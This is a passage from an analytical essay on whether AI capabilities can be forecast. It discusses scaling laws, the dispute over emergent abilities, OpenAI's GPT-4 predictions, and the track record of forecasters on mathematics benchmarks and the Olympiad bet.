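A government would have cared less about addition than about another result in the same paper, on fake news. For each model, about 80 Americans read short news articles and judged whether a person or a machine had written them. They were right 76 per cent of the time for the smallest model, 55 per cent for the 13-billion-parameter one and 52 per cent for GPT-3, barely better than chance. This trend was bumpy, but a forecaster could have extended it and come close. So a skill with obvious potential for misuse can improve gradually,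 even when a harmless one like addition improves suddenly. But the results for the smaller models came out in the same paper as GPT-3's, too late to warn anyone about it.

### Smooth averages and abrupt skills

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, a 2022 paper by Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic, contains the fullest discussion of this pattern. It uses "smooth general capability scaling" to mean that loss on a broad range of text falls predictably with scale, and that lower loss tends, on average, to go with better results on many tasks. It uses "abrupt specific capability scaling" to mean that a model becomes good at one particular task quite suddenly at some size.

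A model's overall loss can be predictable even when its individual skills are not, because an average hides what happens to any one task. This has been compared to the weather, where the average for a season is much easier to predict than a given day. The comparison slightly understates the difficulty of forecasting AI. A meteorologist who cannot say whether it will rain on Tuesday at least knows that rain is possible, whereas nobody has a complete list of the skills the next model might acquire.

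Ganguli and colleagues give three examples of skills that improved abruptly as models grew. The first is GPT-3's jump in three-digit addition. The second is the performance of DeepMind's Gopher model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, while the full version scored 60 per cent. In the third, Google's models for writing computer programs hardly improved over a hundredfold increase in size, then went from solving 6 per cent of problems to 13 per cent when their size next doubled.

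These three examples are not equally strong evidence of sudden improvement. The full Gopher has 280 billion parameters, nearly fifty times as many as the versions that scored close to chance, so its score may have climbed gradually at sizes the comparison leaves out. The program-writing score about doubled, from 6 to 13 per cent, but a model that still fails 87 per cent of the problems has hardly gained a new skill. Addition is the clearest case, but even there researchers have since disputed how much of the jump comes from the scoring method. Ganguli and colleagues wrote that it was not clear when or why abrupt improvements happen.

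In the original scaling-law paper, published in January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues wrote that smooth improvements in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability". They compared this to economic growth, which is steady in total but does not show which new technologies lie behind it. They also left open whether a lower loss would lead to better results on the language tasks that people care about. Their forecast of GPT-3's loss therefore came with a caution against inferring the model's skills from it.

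### Skills that people find after training

So far the surprise has come from the training run, but Anderljung and colleagues noted that testing will not find everything a finished model can do. Ganguli and colleagues had put this more strongly a year earlier, writing that even after a model is trained, creators and users "may not be aware of most ...".

One of Ganguli and colleagues' examples is AI Dungeon, a video game whose makers had fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing. Players discovered that the right inputs could get it to discuss any subject, which in practice gave them general access to GPT-3. In their own experiment, the researchers also found that language models became better at recommending products or films as they grew, even though this is normally a job for specialised software and the models had seen very little data for it.

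Researchers made a bigger discovery in 2022, two years after GPT-3. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021, since updated), they found that large language models solved harder problems in mathematics and logic if the examples in the prompt included intermediate reasoning steps. Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" before the answer was then enough. This changes neither the model nor its training loss. A chart of compute or loss would therefore have shown no change when users gained this ability, and an official who had carefully tested the model at its release would have missed it too.

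### What warning there was of GPT-3

A trend in loss had been published four months earlier. Few-shot learning and arithmetic had no published trend, apart from GPT-2's poor scores on tasks it wasn't trained for. So the answer to the first question is yes for loss, and the answer to the second is no.

A scaling law predicts the loss that a given amount of compute will produce, but the forecaster still has to guess when somebody will pay for that compute. The best public guide to the date was the size of earlier language models, which Brown and colleagues list. The largest grew from 100 million parameters in 2018 to 17 billion in early 2020, at least a tenfold increase a year. At that pace the next tenfold increase was due within about a year, and it came within months, with GPT-3. This error is small by the standards of the CIA's estimates, though it concerns the model's size rather than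 its abilities.

The people who discovered the trend acted on it by training GPT-3. Ganguli and colleagues argue that the main practical effect of scaling laws is to encourage such investments. A company can work out in advance how much compute, data and model size it needs for a given result and compare the cost with the likely benefit, which they say "de-risks" the investment. The forecast that was supposed to warn outsiders therefore gave developers a reason to go faster. An official who read the paper that reported the trend would have learned only that language models were going to get better at predicting text.

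### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

By the time of GPT-4, OpenAI was making its forecasts deliberately. The training run was too big for engineers to adjust by trial and error, so they built methods that would behave the same way in small runs as in large ones. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the results. The first forecast was of the final loss, from the formula

L(C) = aC^b + c

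where C is the training compute and a, b and c are constants that the researchers fit to small runs. The constant c stands for the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove.

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how well it predicts text, by fitting a scaling law to models that had used no more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after the main training run began, without looking at any partial results, and measured the loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. The forecast was very accurate. If Epoch AI's outside estimate of GPT-4's compute is right, the largest of the small models used no more compute than GPT-2.

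The second forecast is more interesting, because it concerned a skill. HumanEval is a benchmark on which a model writes short functions in the programming language Python, and a function passes if it works. Here OpenAI extrapolated from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, using the relationship

−E[log(pass rate)] = α × C^(−k)

where α and k are positive constants and E is an average over problems. For each problem, one takes the logarithm of the share of attempts that pass, then averages these logarithms and drops the minus sign. A value of 2.3 corresponds to a typical pass rate of 10 per cent and a value of 0.69 to one of 50 per cent. As compute grows, the value shrinks towards zero along a power law, just as loss does.

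OpenAI registered these predictions before training ended, using only information from before training began. The researchers left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. They published the chart for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

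This is real evidence for the trendline argument, since people use language models to write code and OpenAI forecast that skill across a thousandfold gap in compute. But the forecast covered only skills that small models already had to a slight degree. Nobody can estimate a pass rate close to zero, so OpenAI included only problems that every model in the comparison could solve at least once in many attempts. Three-digit addition might just have qualified, as the smallest GPT-3 model got about three sums in 2,000 right. A skill that small models lack completely would not have qualified, and governments most need warning about skills of that kind.

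OpenAI also reported a failure of prediction. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public competition, had collected tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. One, Hindsight Neglect, asks whether a person was right to take a bet given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had got worse at this as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Anyone who had extended the published trend would have expected GPT-4 to do badly on a task that it did well.

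GPT-4 became famous for its exam scores, and OpenAI reports no advance prediction for any of them. GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10 per cent of test takers, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored around the bottom 10 per cent. The percentiles exaggerate the change somewhat, since the score rose from 213 to 298 out of 400. In the semifinal of a biology olympiad, GPT-3.5 scored at about the 32nd percentile and GPT-4 at the 99th. But both models scored 2 out of 5 in English literature and ranked in the bottom 5 per cent on Codeforces, a competitive programming site.

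*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces a prediction problem specific to multiple-choice tests to the probability that a model gives to the wrong options.

### Who could see the GPT-4 forecasts

While GPT-4 was in training, nobody outside OpenAI could see these predictions except those it chose to tell. OpenAI published them in March 2023, in the same report that announced the finished model. It withheld the model's size, training compute, hardware, data and training method, citing competition and safety. Its charts show compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers can see that the points lie on the line but cannot tell how much compute any of them took or use the line to forecast another developer's model. OpenAI also did not disclose where it registered its HumanEval predictions or who could inspect them, so outsiders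 cannot verify the dates.

Outsiders had the 2020 scaling law. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* notes that Hoffmann and colleagues refined it in 2022 into a better rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more data. From this, outsiders could expect a larger model to have a lower loss. They had no published forecast of its coding ability, let alone its exam results. They also had no date for it, because they didn't know when OpenAI had started training or on what scale.

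Unlike the public, OpenAI's leaders had the forecasts in time to use them. The forecasts concerned one model already in training, so they were closer to tactical warning than to strategic warning. According to the report, OpenAI used them to gain confidence in the training run. The report also says that knowing a model's capabilities before training "can improve decisions around alignment, safety, and deployment", and that OpenAI planned to register predictions for various capabilities before future large runs. If OpenAI had published such predictions as it made them, the public would have had something much closer to the warning that trendline enthusiasts describe.

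Governments commissioned a joint scientific assessment of advanced AI only in November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, eight months after GPT-4 came out. The interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (May 2024), drew on 75 experts, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. It reported "no consensus on how to predict future progress". Some of the experts thought a slowdown was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely.

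## The dispute over emergent abilities: real jumps or effects of measurement

In 2022 researchers at Google, Stanford and other institutions listed dozens of sudden improvements like GPT-3's at addition, which they called emergent abilities. A year later three researchers at Stanford replied that many of the jumps came from the way people had scored the answers. If the jumps are real, a public chart can stay flat until the skill arrives, but if they come from the scoring, someone who plotted the smoother underlying trend might have seen the skill coming.

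### The 2022 catalogue

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a chart of score against training compute, scores stay at the level of random guessing until models reach a certain size, then rise well above it. They add that nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating the scores of smaller models. This follows because those scores are flat, and it rules out only forecasts made by that method.

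One of their charts shows scores on a BIG-Bench test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. BIG-Bench is a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by many researchers. The GPT-3 models score close to zero until training compute reaches about 2 × 10²² operations, and then the score jumps. Google's LaMDA models make the same jump at about 10²³. A forecast for LaMDA based on GPT-3's threshold would have been too low by a factor of five.

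A second chart shows results on Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and DeepMind's Chinchilla did no better than chance, even in their largest versions. Brown and colleagues, who had built GPT-3, suspected that its design was the cause and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google then trained PaLM, which has the same basic design as GPT-3 but used about eight times the compute, and it scored above chance. GPT-3's developers had therefore taken a flat trend as a likely limit of the design, when more compute was enough to get past it.

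For the catalogue, two of the co-authors sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand.

| What happened to scores as models grew | Tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Rose smoothly | 58 | Simple arithmetic, general knowledge |
| Jumped with GPT-3 or LaMDA | 25 | Unscrambling words, spotting irony |
| Jumped only with PaLM | 42 | Finding logical fallacies, language identification |
| Stayed at chance for every model | 45 | Sudoku, program synthesis |
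| Some other pattern | 40 | Tasks with too few questions, or scores that fell |

About a third of the tasks were therefore emergent, and it was hard to predict which ones from their subject matter. The share was highest for analogies, word meanings, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding. It was fairly low for mathematics, although some of the first examples of emergence came from arithmetic.

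The catalogue also includes techniques that help only large models. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering did not beat ordinary prompting until training compute reached about 10²³ operations. An evaluator who tried this on a small model would have concluded that it was useless.

The thresholds can also shift. On 14 tasks, a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance where GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA did not, although it was smaller and had used less compute than either. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data may explain this. In another case, researchers first found that one kind of fine-tuning taught models to follow instructions only if they had at least 68 billion parameters. Another group soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion. A government that set an alarm at the compute level where a skill first appeared would soon miss smaller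 models that had the same skill but used less compute.

### The measurement objection

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, accept that the charts show jumps. They deny that the models themselves changed suddenly. Their explanation starts from the scaling law. As loss falls smoothly, the probability p that a model gives to the correct token rises smoothly too:

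p = e^(−loss)

Now suppose that an answer consists of k tokens and that the marker gives credit only if all of them are right. If the model's errors are independent of one another, its chance of getting credit is

p^k

The table shows this calculation for a ten-token answer. The model in each row improves on the one above it by the same amount.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right | Average number of wrong tokens |
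|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.65 | 0.01 | 3.5 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, by 1.5 from each model to the next, while the number of perfect answers is close to zero for the first two models, rises a little for the third and rises sharply for the fourth.

Small tests make this worse. On a test of 100 questions, the first model would most likely get none right, and nobody could tell it apart from a model with no ability. Developers also train few very large models, so only a few points fall on the steep part of the curve, which can then look like a single step. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not really independent, but the curves from their formula look much like the published ones.

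The researchers tested the idea in three ways, the first using GPT-3 and its successor InstructGPT on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under the usual scoring, the models' performance jumped. The researchers then rescored the same answers by counting how many tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct each of them, and found that performance improved smoothly with model size. They also wrote many more test questions and found that, under the usual scoring, even the smallest model got more answers right than chance would explain. This second result is more useful for warning because it shows that a larger test would have been enough to find the skill early, even with the more demanding measure.

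The second test was a survey of BIG-Bench. Its tasks use 39 preferred measures of performance, and signs of emergence appeared under at most five. Two measures accounted for more than 92 per cent of the cases that Wei had labelled by hand: exact match, which requires the whole answer to be right, and multiple-choice grade, which gives a point only if the model ranks the right option first. This is weaker evidence if many of the tasks use those two measures anyway. But Schaeffer and colleagues also took tasks on which LaMDA had jumped under multiple-choice grade. The jumps disappeared when they rescored the tasks with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth.

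In the third test, they deliberately produced apparent jumps in computer vision, where they knew of no reports of emergence. They trained small networks to compress photographs and rebuild them, and the error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the photographs whose error fell below a cutoff, the networks appeared to acquire the skill all at once. Networks that classify handwritten characters showed a similar jump when they had to classify several in a row correctly to get credit.

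This shows that scoring alone can produce a jump, but not that it produced every jump in the catalogue. Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities, only that some reported ones appear to be mirages. They also raise the possibility of luck. At least 220 tasks, about 40 measures for each and about ten families of models give researchers nearly 90,000 combinations to search, and a few would probably show a jump by chance.

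Publicity for the paper was less cautious. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI told readers that the work could "perhaps put that particular concern about AI to bed". Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence. An official who saw only the Stanford article could have concluded that AI would bring no surprises, which the paper does not say.

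### Evidence that some jumps are real

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. For six tasks on which LaMDA's score jumped, they also measured the loss on the correct answers. The loss improved even among small models whose scores were no better than chance. On the three tasks where the model had to write its own answer, the loss curve also bent where the score jumped. On another set of three written tasks, giving credit for partly correct answers did not remove the jump. The two groups agree that something improves before the score does, but disagree about whether that underlying improvement is smooth.

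GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition allow a rough check of how much of the jump comes from the scoring. If each answer has three digits and all must be right, the chance of getting one digit right is the cube root of the score. For the smallest model this is 0.11, hardly better than picking digits at random. It rises to only 0.21 over a fiftyfold increase in size, then to 0.44 in a model twice as big and 0.93 in the full GPT-3. The calculation is crude, since some answers have four digits and errors are not independent. Still, the scoring seems to explain much of the jump, but not why accuracy per digit rises faster among the larger models.

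In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and plotted their scores on twelve benchmarks against training loss instead of compute. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whether they were big models early in training or small ones trained for longer.

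Scores on eight of the benchmarks rose steadily from the start as loss fell. The other four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems. On these four, every model scored no better than chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then scores began to climb. Du and colleagues think the patterns differ because the first eight tests are easier.

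They repeated the analysis for MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, the probability that the model assigned to the right option and the Brier score. Both showed a break near the same loss. The Brier score also improved before the break, but this does not necessarily support Schaeffer and colleagues, because the score can improve without the model getting any better at identifying the right answer. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its confidence in one option at random has an average Brier score of 1.5, while a model that gives each option 25 per cent has a score of 0.75, where lower is better. The second model scores better only because its probabilities are less extreme. Wei and colleagues had noticed that larger LaMDA models gave less extreme probabilities on three multiple-choice tasks, so this effect may account for some of the smoothness in the rescored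 LaMDA results.

A threshold in loss would be useful to a forecaster because loss is the quantity that scaling laws predict best. If a dangerous skill appeared at a loss of 2.2, a company could work out how much compute would reach it. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) supports the general idea of a loss threshold. It found that several small models gained particular skills at nearly the same loss regardless of size, though the smallest model was a partial exception. But Du and colleagues could locate the threshold only because some of their models had crossed it. The figure of 2.2 also depends on the text they used and how they divided it into tokens, so another developer's models would have a different threshold.

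Luck in training can also affect whether a jump appears. Each training run starts from random numbers determined by a setting called the seed, and developers normally train only one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) used hundreds of seeds to train small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results fell into two groups, with some models succeeding and others failing. Someone who plots one model of each size may therefore see a smooth line or a sudden jump, depending on the seeds. The share of runs that succeeded grew gradually with size, though none succeeded below a certain minimum size.

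The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure based on loss, so the scoring had not created them. In a test closer to a real language model, they took two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, reset the last part of each network to random values, and retrained it 80 times on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When these questions made up a tenth of the text, copies of the version with 0.5 billion parameters again split into two groups. Some never learned to give a valid multiple-choice answer, while others reached at least the 25 per cent expected from guessing. All the copies of the 1.5-billion version learned the format.

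If this holds for the largest models, forecasts should be given as probabilities. A company could say that a model of a given size had a 30 per cent chance of acquiring some skill, but not whether it would. If one model failed to acquire the skill, that would be weak evidence that models of that size were safe, since the next one trained might acquire it. Nobody has shown how much luck matters at that scale, because repeating such a training run even a few times would cost too much.

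Small models have supplied most of the other evidence too. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, and interprets them as a sign that the model has really reorganised. This answers the objection about scoring for those models, but it doesn't show whether a system thousands of times larger acquires a complex skill in the same way.

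### Other meanings of emergence

Part of the dispute is about what "emergence" means. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, object that AI researchers use the word for any surprising jump. In the study of complex systems, they write, emergence means that a new, simpler description of a system becomes possible. Engineers can describe flowing water by its mass and pressure without tracking each molecule, and this requires no sudden change. They would call a language model's ability emergent only if the network had also formed a compact internal representation that explained its success.

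The physicist Ross McKenzie defines emergence by novelty, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack. In *Emergence* (2025), he says that unpredictability and sudden change often accompany novelty, but that nobody has shown they are necessary or sufficient. The philosopher Vladimír Havlík thinks that language models do have emergent abilities, because these arise from many simple units cooperating in a network that is very sensitive to small changes. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), he argues that disputes about scoring and loss thresholds miss this point. Most of the AI literature still uses the older meaning of emergence, which is sudden appearance. Krakauer and colleagues report that the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) covers around 100 papers, most of which use the term this way.

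These definitions may well be better science, but they don't depend on whether an ability comes as a surprise. An ability that is emergent in McKenzie's sense could arrive exactly when expected, and one that grows smoothly and meets no definition of emergence could still catch a government unprepared because nobody had measured it. So an official who hears that an ability "is not emergent" still doesn't know how much notice there will be.

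### Attempts to forecast task scores

The practical test is whether researchers can now predict how well a model will do at a particular task. Loss on ordinary text is predictable, so much of this work tries to get from loss to a score. In 2024 Schaeffer, Miranda, Koyejo and six others examined why this is so hard for multiple-choice tests, in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*

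The difficulty is that the score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. A language model gives most of its probability to continuations that are not among the options, and the scorer ignores these and compares only the options. Suppose that a small model gives 2 per cent to the right option and 1 per cent to the only wrong one, so it earns the point. A larger model gives 4 per cent to the right option, an increase that a scaling law would suggest, but it loses the point because it gives 5 per cent to the wrong one.

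The researchers compared five families of models on twelve benchmarks and measured how closely the result on each question followed training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, about 90 per cent of the questions showed a correlation above 0.75 when the researchers looked only at the probability of the right answer. When they compared that probability with those of the other options, the figure fell to about 40 per cent. Scoring answers as right or wrong lowered it further. Using the Brier score, a continuous measure, instead of right-or-wrong scoring did not reverse the drop caused by including the other options. This qualifies the 2023 paper's advice to use continuous measures for forecasting.

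*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes one remedy, which splits the forecast into two stages. The first formula predicts loss from compute, and the second predicts the score from loss. A developer can fit both by training a series of small models, often called a ladder, and extrapolating to the big model it plans to build. This costs far less than the full training run, but it fails if none of the small models shows the skill. Du and colleagues trained 28 smaller models that all scored near chance on MMLU and GSM8K, so nobody could have fitted a useful line to those scores.

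The link between loss and skill also depends on a model's training data. The review *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that the link holds across changes in model size, design and even how text is divided into tokens, provided the training data stay the same. Researchers inside a company can keep the data fixed for an experiment, but outsiders cannot, because companies change their data between models and seldom disclose them.

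Observational scaling laws suit outsiders better. Ruan and colleagues, who introduced them in 2024, used existing models from different developers instead of training new ones, which takes little money and no cooperation from the companies. However, developers train later models on material that resembles the tests. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* notes that this can make scores look more predictable, but also mixes the effect of compute with that of a model's release date. The trend in scores may therefore partly reflect how much developers have trained their models for the tests.

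Fine-tuning a small model directly on a task can show whether a skill is within reach before models acquire it unaided, which is the idea behind the 2024 paper *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. An experiment in Wei and colleagues' catalogue suggests how much notice this might give. GPT-3 did poorly at adding five-digit numbers, but fine-tuning models to write out their intermediate steps already helped with eight-digit addition at 40 million parameters, less than a thousandth of GPT-3's size. However, the method only works for skills that somebody has already thought of, and testing for a dangerous skill means deliberately training a model to have it.

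Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed existing data on predicting task scores from loss. After the usual mathematical adjustments, the scores closely followed a straight line in only 39 per cent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could also alter the trend completely. A successful forecast on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the same method will work on another, or even on the same benchmark under slightly different conditions.

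*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fitted formula with a neural network that learns from the training histories of many openly available models. On 66 tasks, its predictions of accuracy were off by 1.99 per cent on average, against 3.56 per cent for a standard curve. It also worked on model families that were not in its training data. But it needs a model's accuracy from earlier in training, so only people with access to the unfinished model can use it. Its error on the task that matters could also be much larger than the average.

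In August 2026 *Small-Scale Experiments* still described the field's results as mixed. Some scores jump as models grow, some fall, and some fall before they rise. Choosing measures carefully removes only some of this irregularity. By then researchers could forecast many ordinary skills fairly well if they had access to the models and a suitable test, but they had no general method for forecasting a skill that every available model still lacked.

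### Partial progress and whole tasks

Schaeffer and colleagues treat exact match as a distortion of smooth progress, but it is the right measure for many harms. An attacker who breaks into a computer network may have to find a weakness, get in, obtain higher privileges and reach the right machine, and usually gains little by stopping halfway. Exact match also suits the multi-step hacking tests that evaluators now give to AI models.

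The formula for ten tokens therefore also applies to tasks. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps, all of which must succeed. A forecaster predicts that next year's model will complete each step 90 per cent of the time, plus or minus three percentage points.

| Success at each step | Success at all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.87 | 6% |
| 0.90 | 12% |
| 0.93 | 23% |

An error of three points, which few people would complain about on a benchmark, here produces a nearly fourfold range in the result that a government cares about. Even an error of two points, about the average that *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* reports for benchmark accuracy, would leave a range from 8 to 19 per cent. A smooth and accurate trend for the individual steps can therefore give a poor forecast for the whole task.

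Real attempts differ from this model. An AI system may notice and correct a mistake, or a person may take over at the hardest step, and either would raise the chance of success. Repetition matters even more, because a system that succeeds in 6 per cent of attempts will succeed at least once in 20 independent attempts about 71 per cent of the time. If attempts take few resources and nobody notices the failures, a system is already dangerous at a success rate that looks harmless on a chart, but it poses much less of a threat if the first failure alerts the defenders. The success rate at which a system becomes dangerous therefore depends partly on the target and its defences.

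People may also start using a model for a task only once its accuracy passes some threshold. An accountant has no use for a model that gets one sum in ten right, but might rely on one that gets 99 in 100 right. If so, use would rise suddenly even though the model had improved gradually. Schaeffer and colleagues raise this possibility and write that they know of no study that has measured it.

The smooth measures in this dispute nearly all came too late to warn anyone. Schaeffer and colleagues counted the incorrect tokens in GPT-3's arithmetic answers in 2023, about three years after the model came out. Anyone with access to the smaller models could have done so earlier, but nobody had a reason to choose that measure. OpenAI chose a continuous measure of GPT-4's programming ability in advance, and it worked well, but the company did not say what pass rate would be a cause for concern. A smooth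 measure can give warning only if someone picks it before the skill appears and works out which level would be dangerous.

Wei and colleagues' 2022 catalogue lists 45 tasks on which no model it covered did better than chance, including program synthesis and a Python programming challenge. They called such tasks prime candidates for future emergence but gave no dates or trend line. The list can still serve as strategic warning, which doesn't require a date. A government could draw up a similar list of dangerous tasks and test each new model on it.

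## Mathematics benchmarks: how people who forecast from public scores have done

People who follow AI can forecast benchmark scores by fitting curves, but they can also consider the money going into the field and the ideas researchers have yet to try. Mathematics is a good test of this kind of judgement because its answers are right or wrong and several groups recorded forecasts before the results came in.

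### The contest of 2021

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Participants predicted the best score that any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The benchmarks included MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and MATH, a set of problems from contests for strong American high-school students, presented without answer choices.

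When the MATH benchmark came out in early 2021, the best model got about 7 per cent right. The blog Planned Obsolescence quotes the benchmark's creators as finding that accuracy was "increasing very slowly with model size". They wrote that if this continued, substantial progress would take better algorithms and not just larger models.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual best score |
|---|---|---|
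| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images that someone has altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The participants also gave ranges they thought 90 per cent likely to contain the result. The scores on MATH and MMLU were both above the top of the range, so the participants had put the chance of scores that high at roughly one in twenty or less. On MATH they had thought even a score of 20 per cent extremely unlikely. They did not expect a score of about 52 per cent until June 2025, three years after a model reached it.

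The model was Minerva, which Google had trained further on a large amount of mathematical text. The MATH paper was therefore right that scale alone would not be enough, but the other advances needed came much sooner than its chart suggested. Google published on the last day that counted. If it had published a day later, the best score by the deadline would have been about 7 per cent, and the forecast of 12.7 per cent would have looked too optimistic. Scoring a forecast on a single date can be misleading when progress comes in jumps, although the forecast of 21 per cent for June 2023 would have failed either way.

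Forecasters outside the Hypermind contest also underestimated progress, so the contest's design may not fully explain its participants' error. Its prizes came to only about $80 per person for each benchmark, and its software limited how wide a range participants could enter. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026 with no such limits. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance that the score would be above 50 per cent even by then. Steinhardt himself had expected slower progress than the Hypermind forecasters did. In a talk later that year, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, Steinhardt (2022) told mathematicians and AI researchers that progress had been much faster than predicted.

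### Forecasts after the surprise

In July 2022, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts, with his reasoning, for scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks in June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that both scores were well inside his range. MATH reached 69.6 per cent, slightly lower than he had expected, and MMLU was slightly higher than he had expected. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well.

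He had listed possible sources of improvement, such as larger models and better prompting, and estimated how much each might add. Most did contribute, though he forgot that larger models would also train on more data. This method uses public information that a line through past scores leaves out. On MMLU, for instance, he calculated that combining two published systems would already give about 74 per cent. He said at the time that Hypermind's median forecast of 72.5 for a year later was too low, and GPT-4 then scored 86.4.

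Some forecasters were slow to account for new results. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together subject experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting many kinds of events. In the first stage, the superforecasters gave only about a 5 per cent chance that any model would score above 55 per cent on MATH in 2024, although Minerva had already scored 50 per cent. Steinhardt suggests that they may have run out of time to consider Minerva's result, whereas the AI experts had perhaps heard of it. Later in the tournament, one participant cited the failure of the 2021 forecasts as a warning not to underestimate progress.

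Public scores also lagged behind what insiders knew. In a comment on Steinhardt's article, a participant in both contests wrote that he had skipped the MMLU questions because he knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did. He was right to abstain, since he had a duty of confidence, but the forecasts therefore left out the most useful evidence that existed.

The definition of a score mattered too. The MATH forecasts assumed that models would work without a calculator, like the students. In August 2023 researchers reported 84.3 per cent for a version of GPT-4 that could write and run computer code. Excluding this result made the comparison with the students fair. But a government interested in what people can do with a model would care more about that score than about the 69.6 per cent that Steinhardt had forecast well.

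Forecasts from surveys of AI researchers have been similarly mixed. In 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, asked researchers when AI would reach various milestones. Planned Obsolescence judges their answers reasonable overall, though progress came later than they expected in games and robotics and earlier in language. Researchers surveyed in 2022 did worse. Within months, ChatGPT and GPT-4 reached some milestones that the researchers had expected to take years, such as writing a high-school history essay.

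### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. A gold medal usually takes five correct solutions, and in some years four. Two writers on AI risk, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, disagreed about how AI would progress. Christiano expected fairly continuous progress, while Yudkowsky thought large jumps could come with little notice. In November 2021 they looked for an event to which they would therefore assign different odds, and settled on whether an AI system would win gold at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025.

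Christiano (2022) set out the terms of the bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He put the chance of a program winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad at under 8 per cent, and Yudkowsky put it at over 16. Christiano had started at under 4 per cent, but raised his figure after looking through past papers and finding that in some years a program could win gold without solving the hardest problems. He kept the figure of 4 per cent for solving the hardest problem of the year.

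Christiano, who believed in steady trends, gave the lower probability to something that happened, but he had almost no trend to extend. Few people had invested in automated theorem proving, and there was no long series of scores. He relied on his sense of how hard the problems were for machines, and said that the bet would reveal little about extrapolation as a method. His expectation of gradual progress did lower his estimate, though, because programs at the time were far from gold and many intermediate steps would have to fit into four years. He thought a bronze or silver much more likely, at perhaps 20 per cent.

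Yudkowsky had no better data than Christiano. Metaculus forecasters then put the chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at about 8 per cent, and he roughly doubled it. He doubted that anyone could rule out an AI achievement much more than two years ahead, because sceptics tend to keep saying "not for years" until shortly before it happens. He did better than Christiano because he was less sure of what could not happen, though he still thought gold by 2025 was unlikely.

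The two agreed to score the result in bits, according to the ratio of their probabilities. If an AI system won gold, Yudkowsky would gain

log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit

and if none did, Christiano would gain

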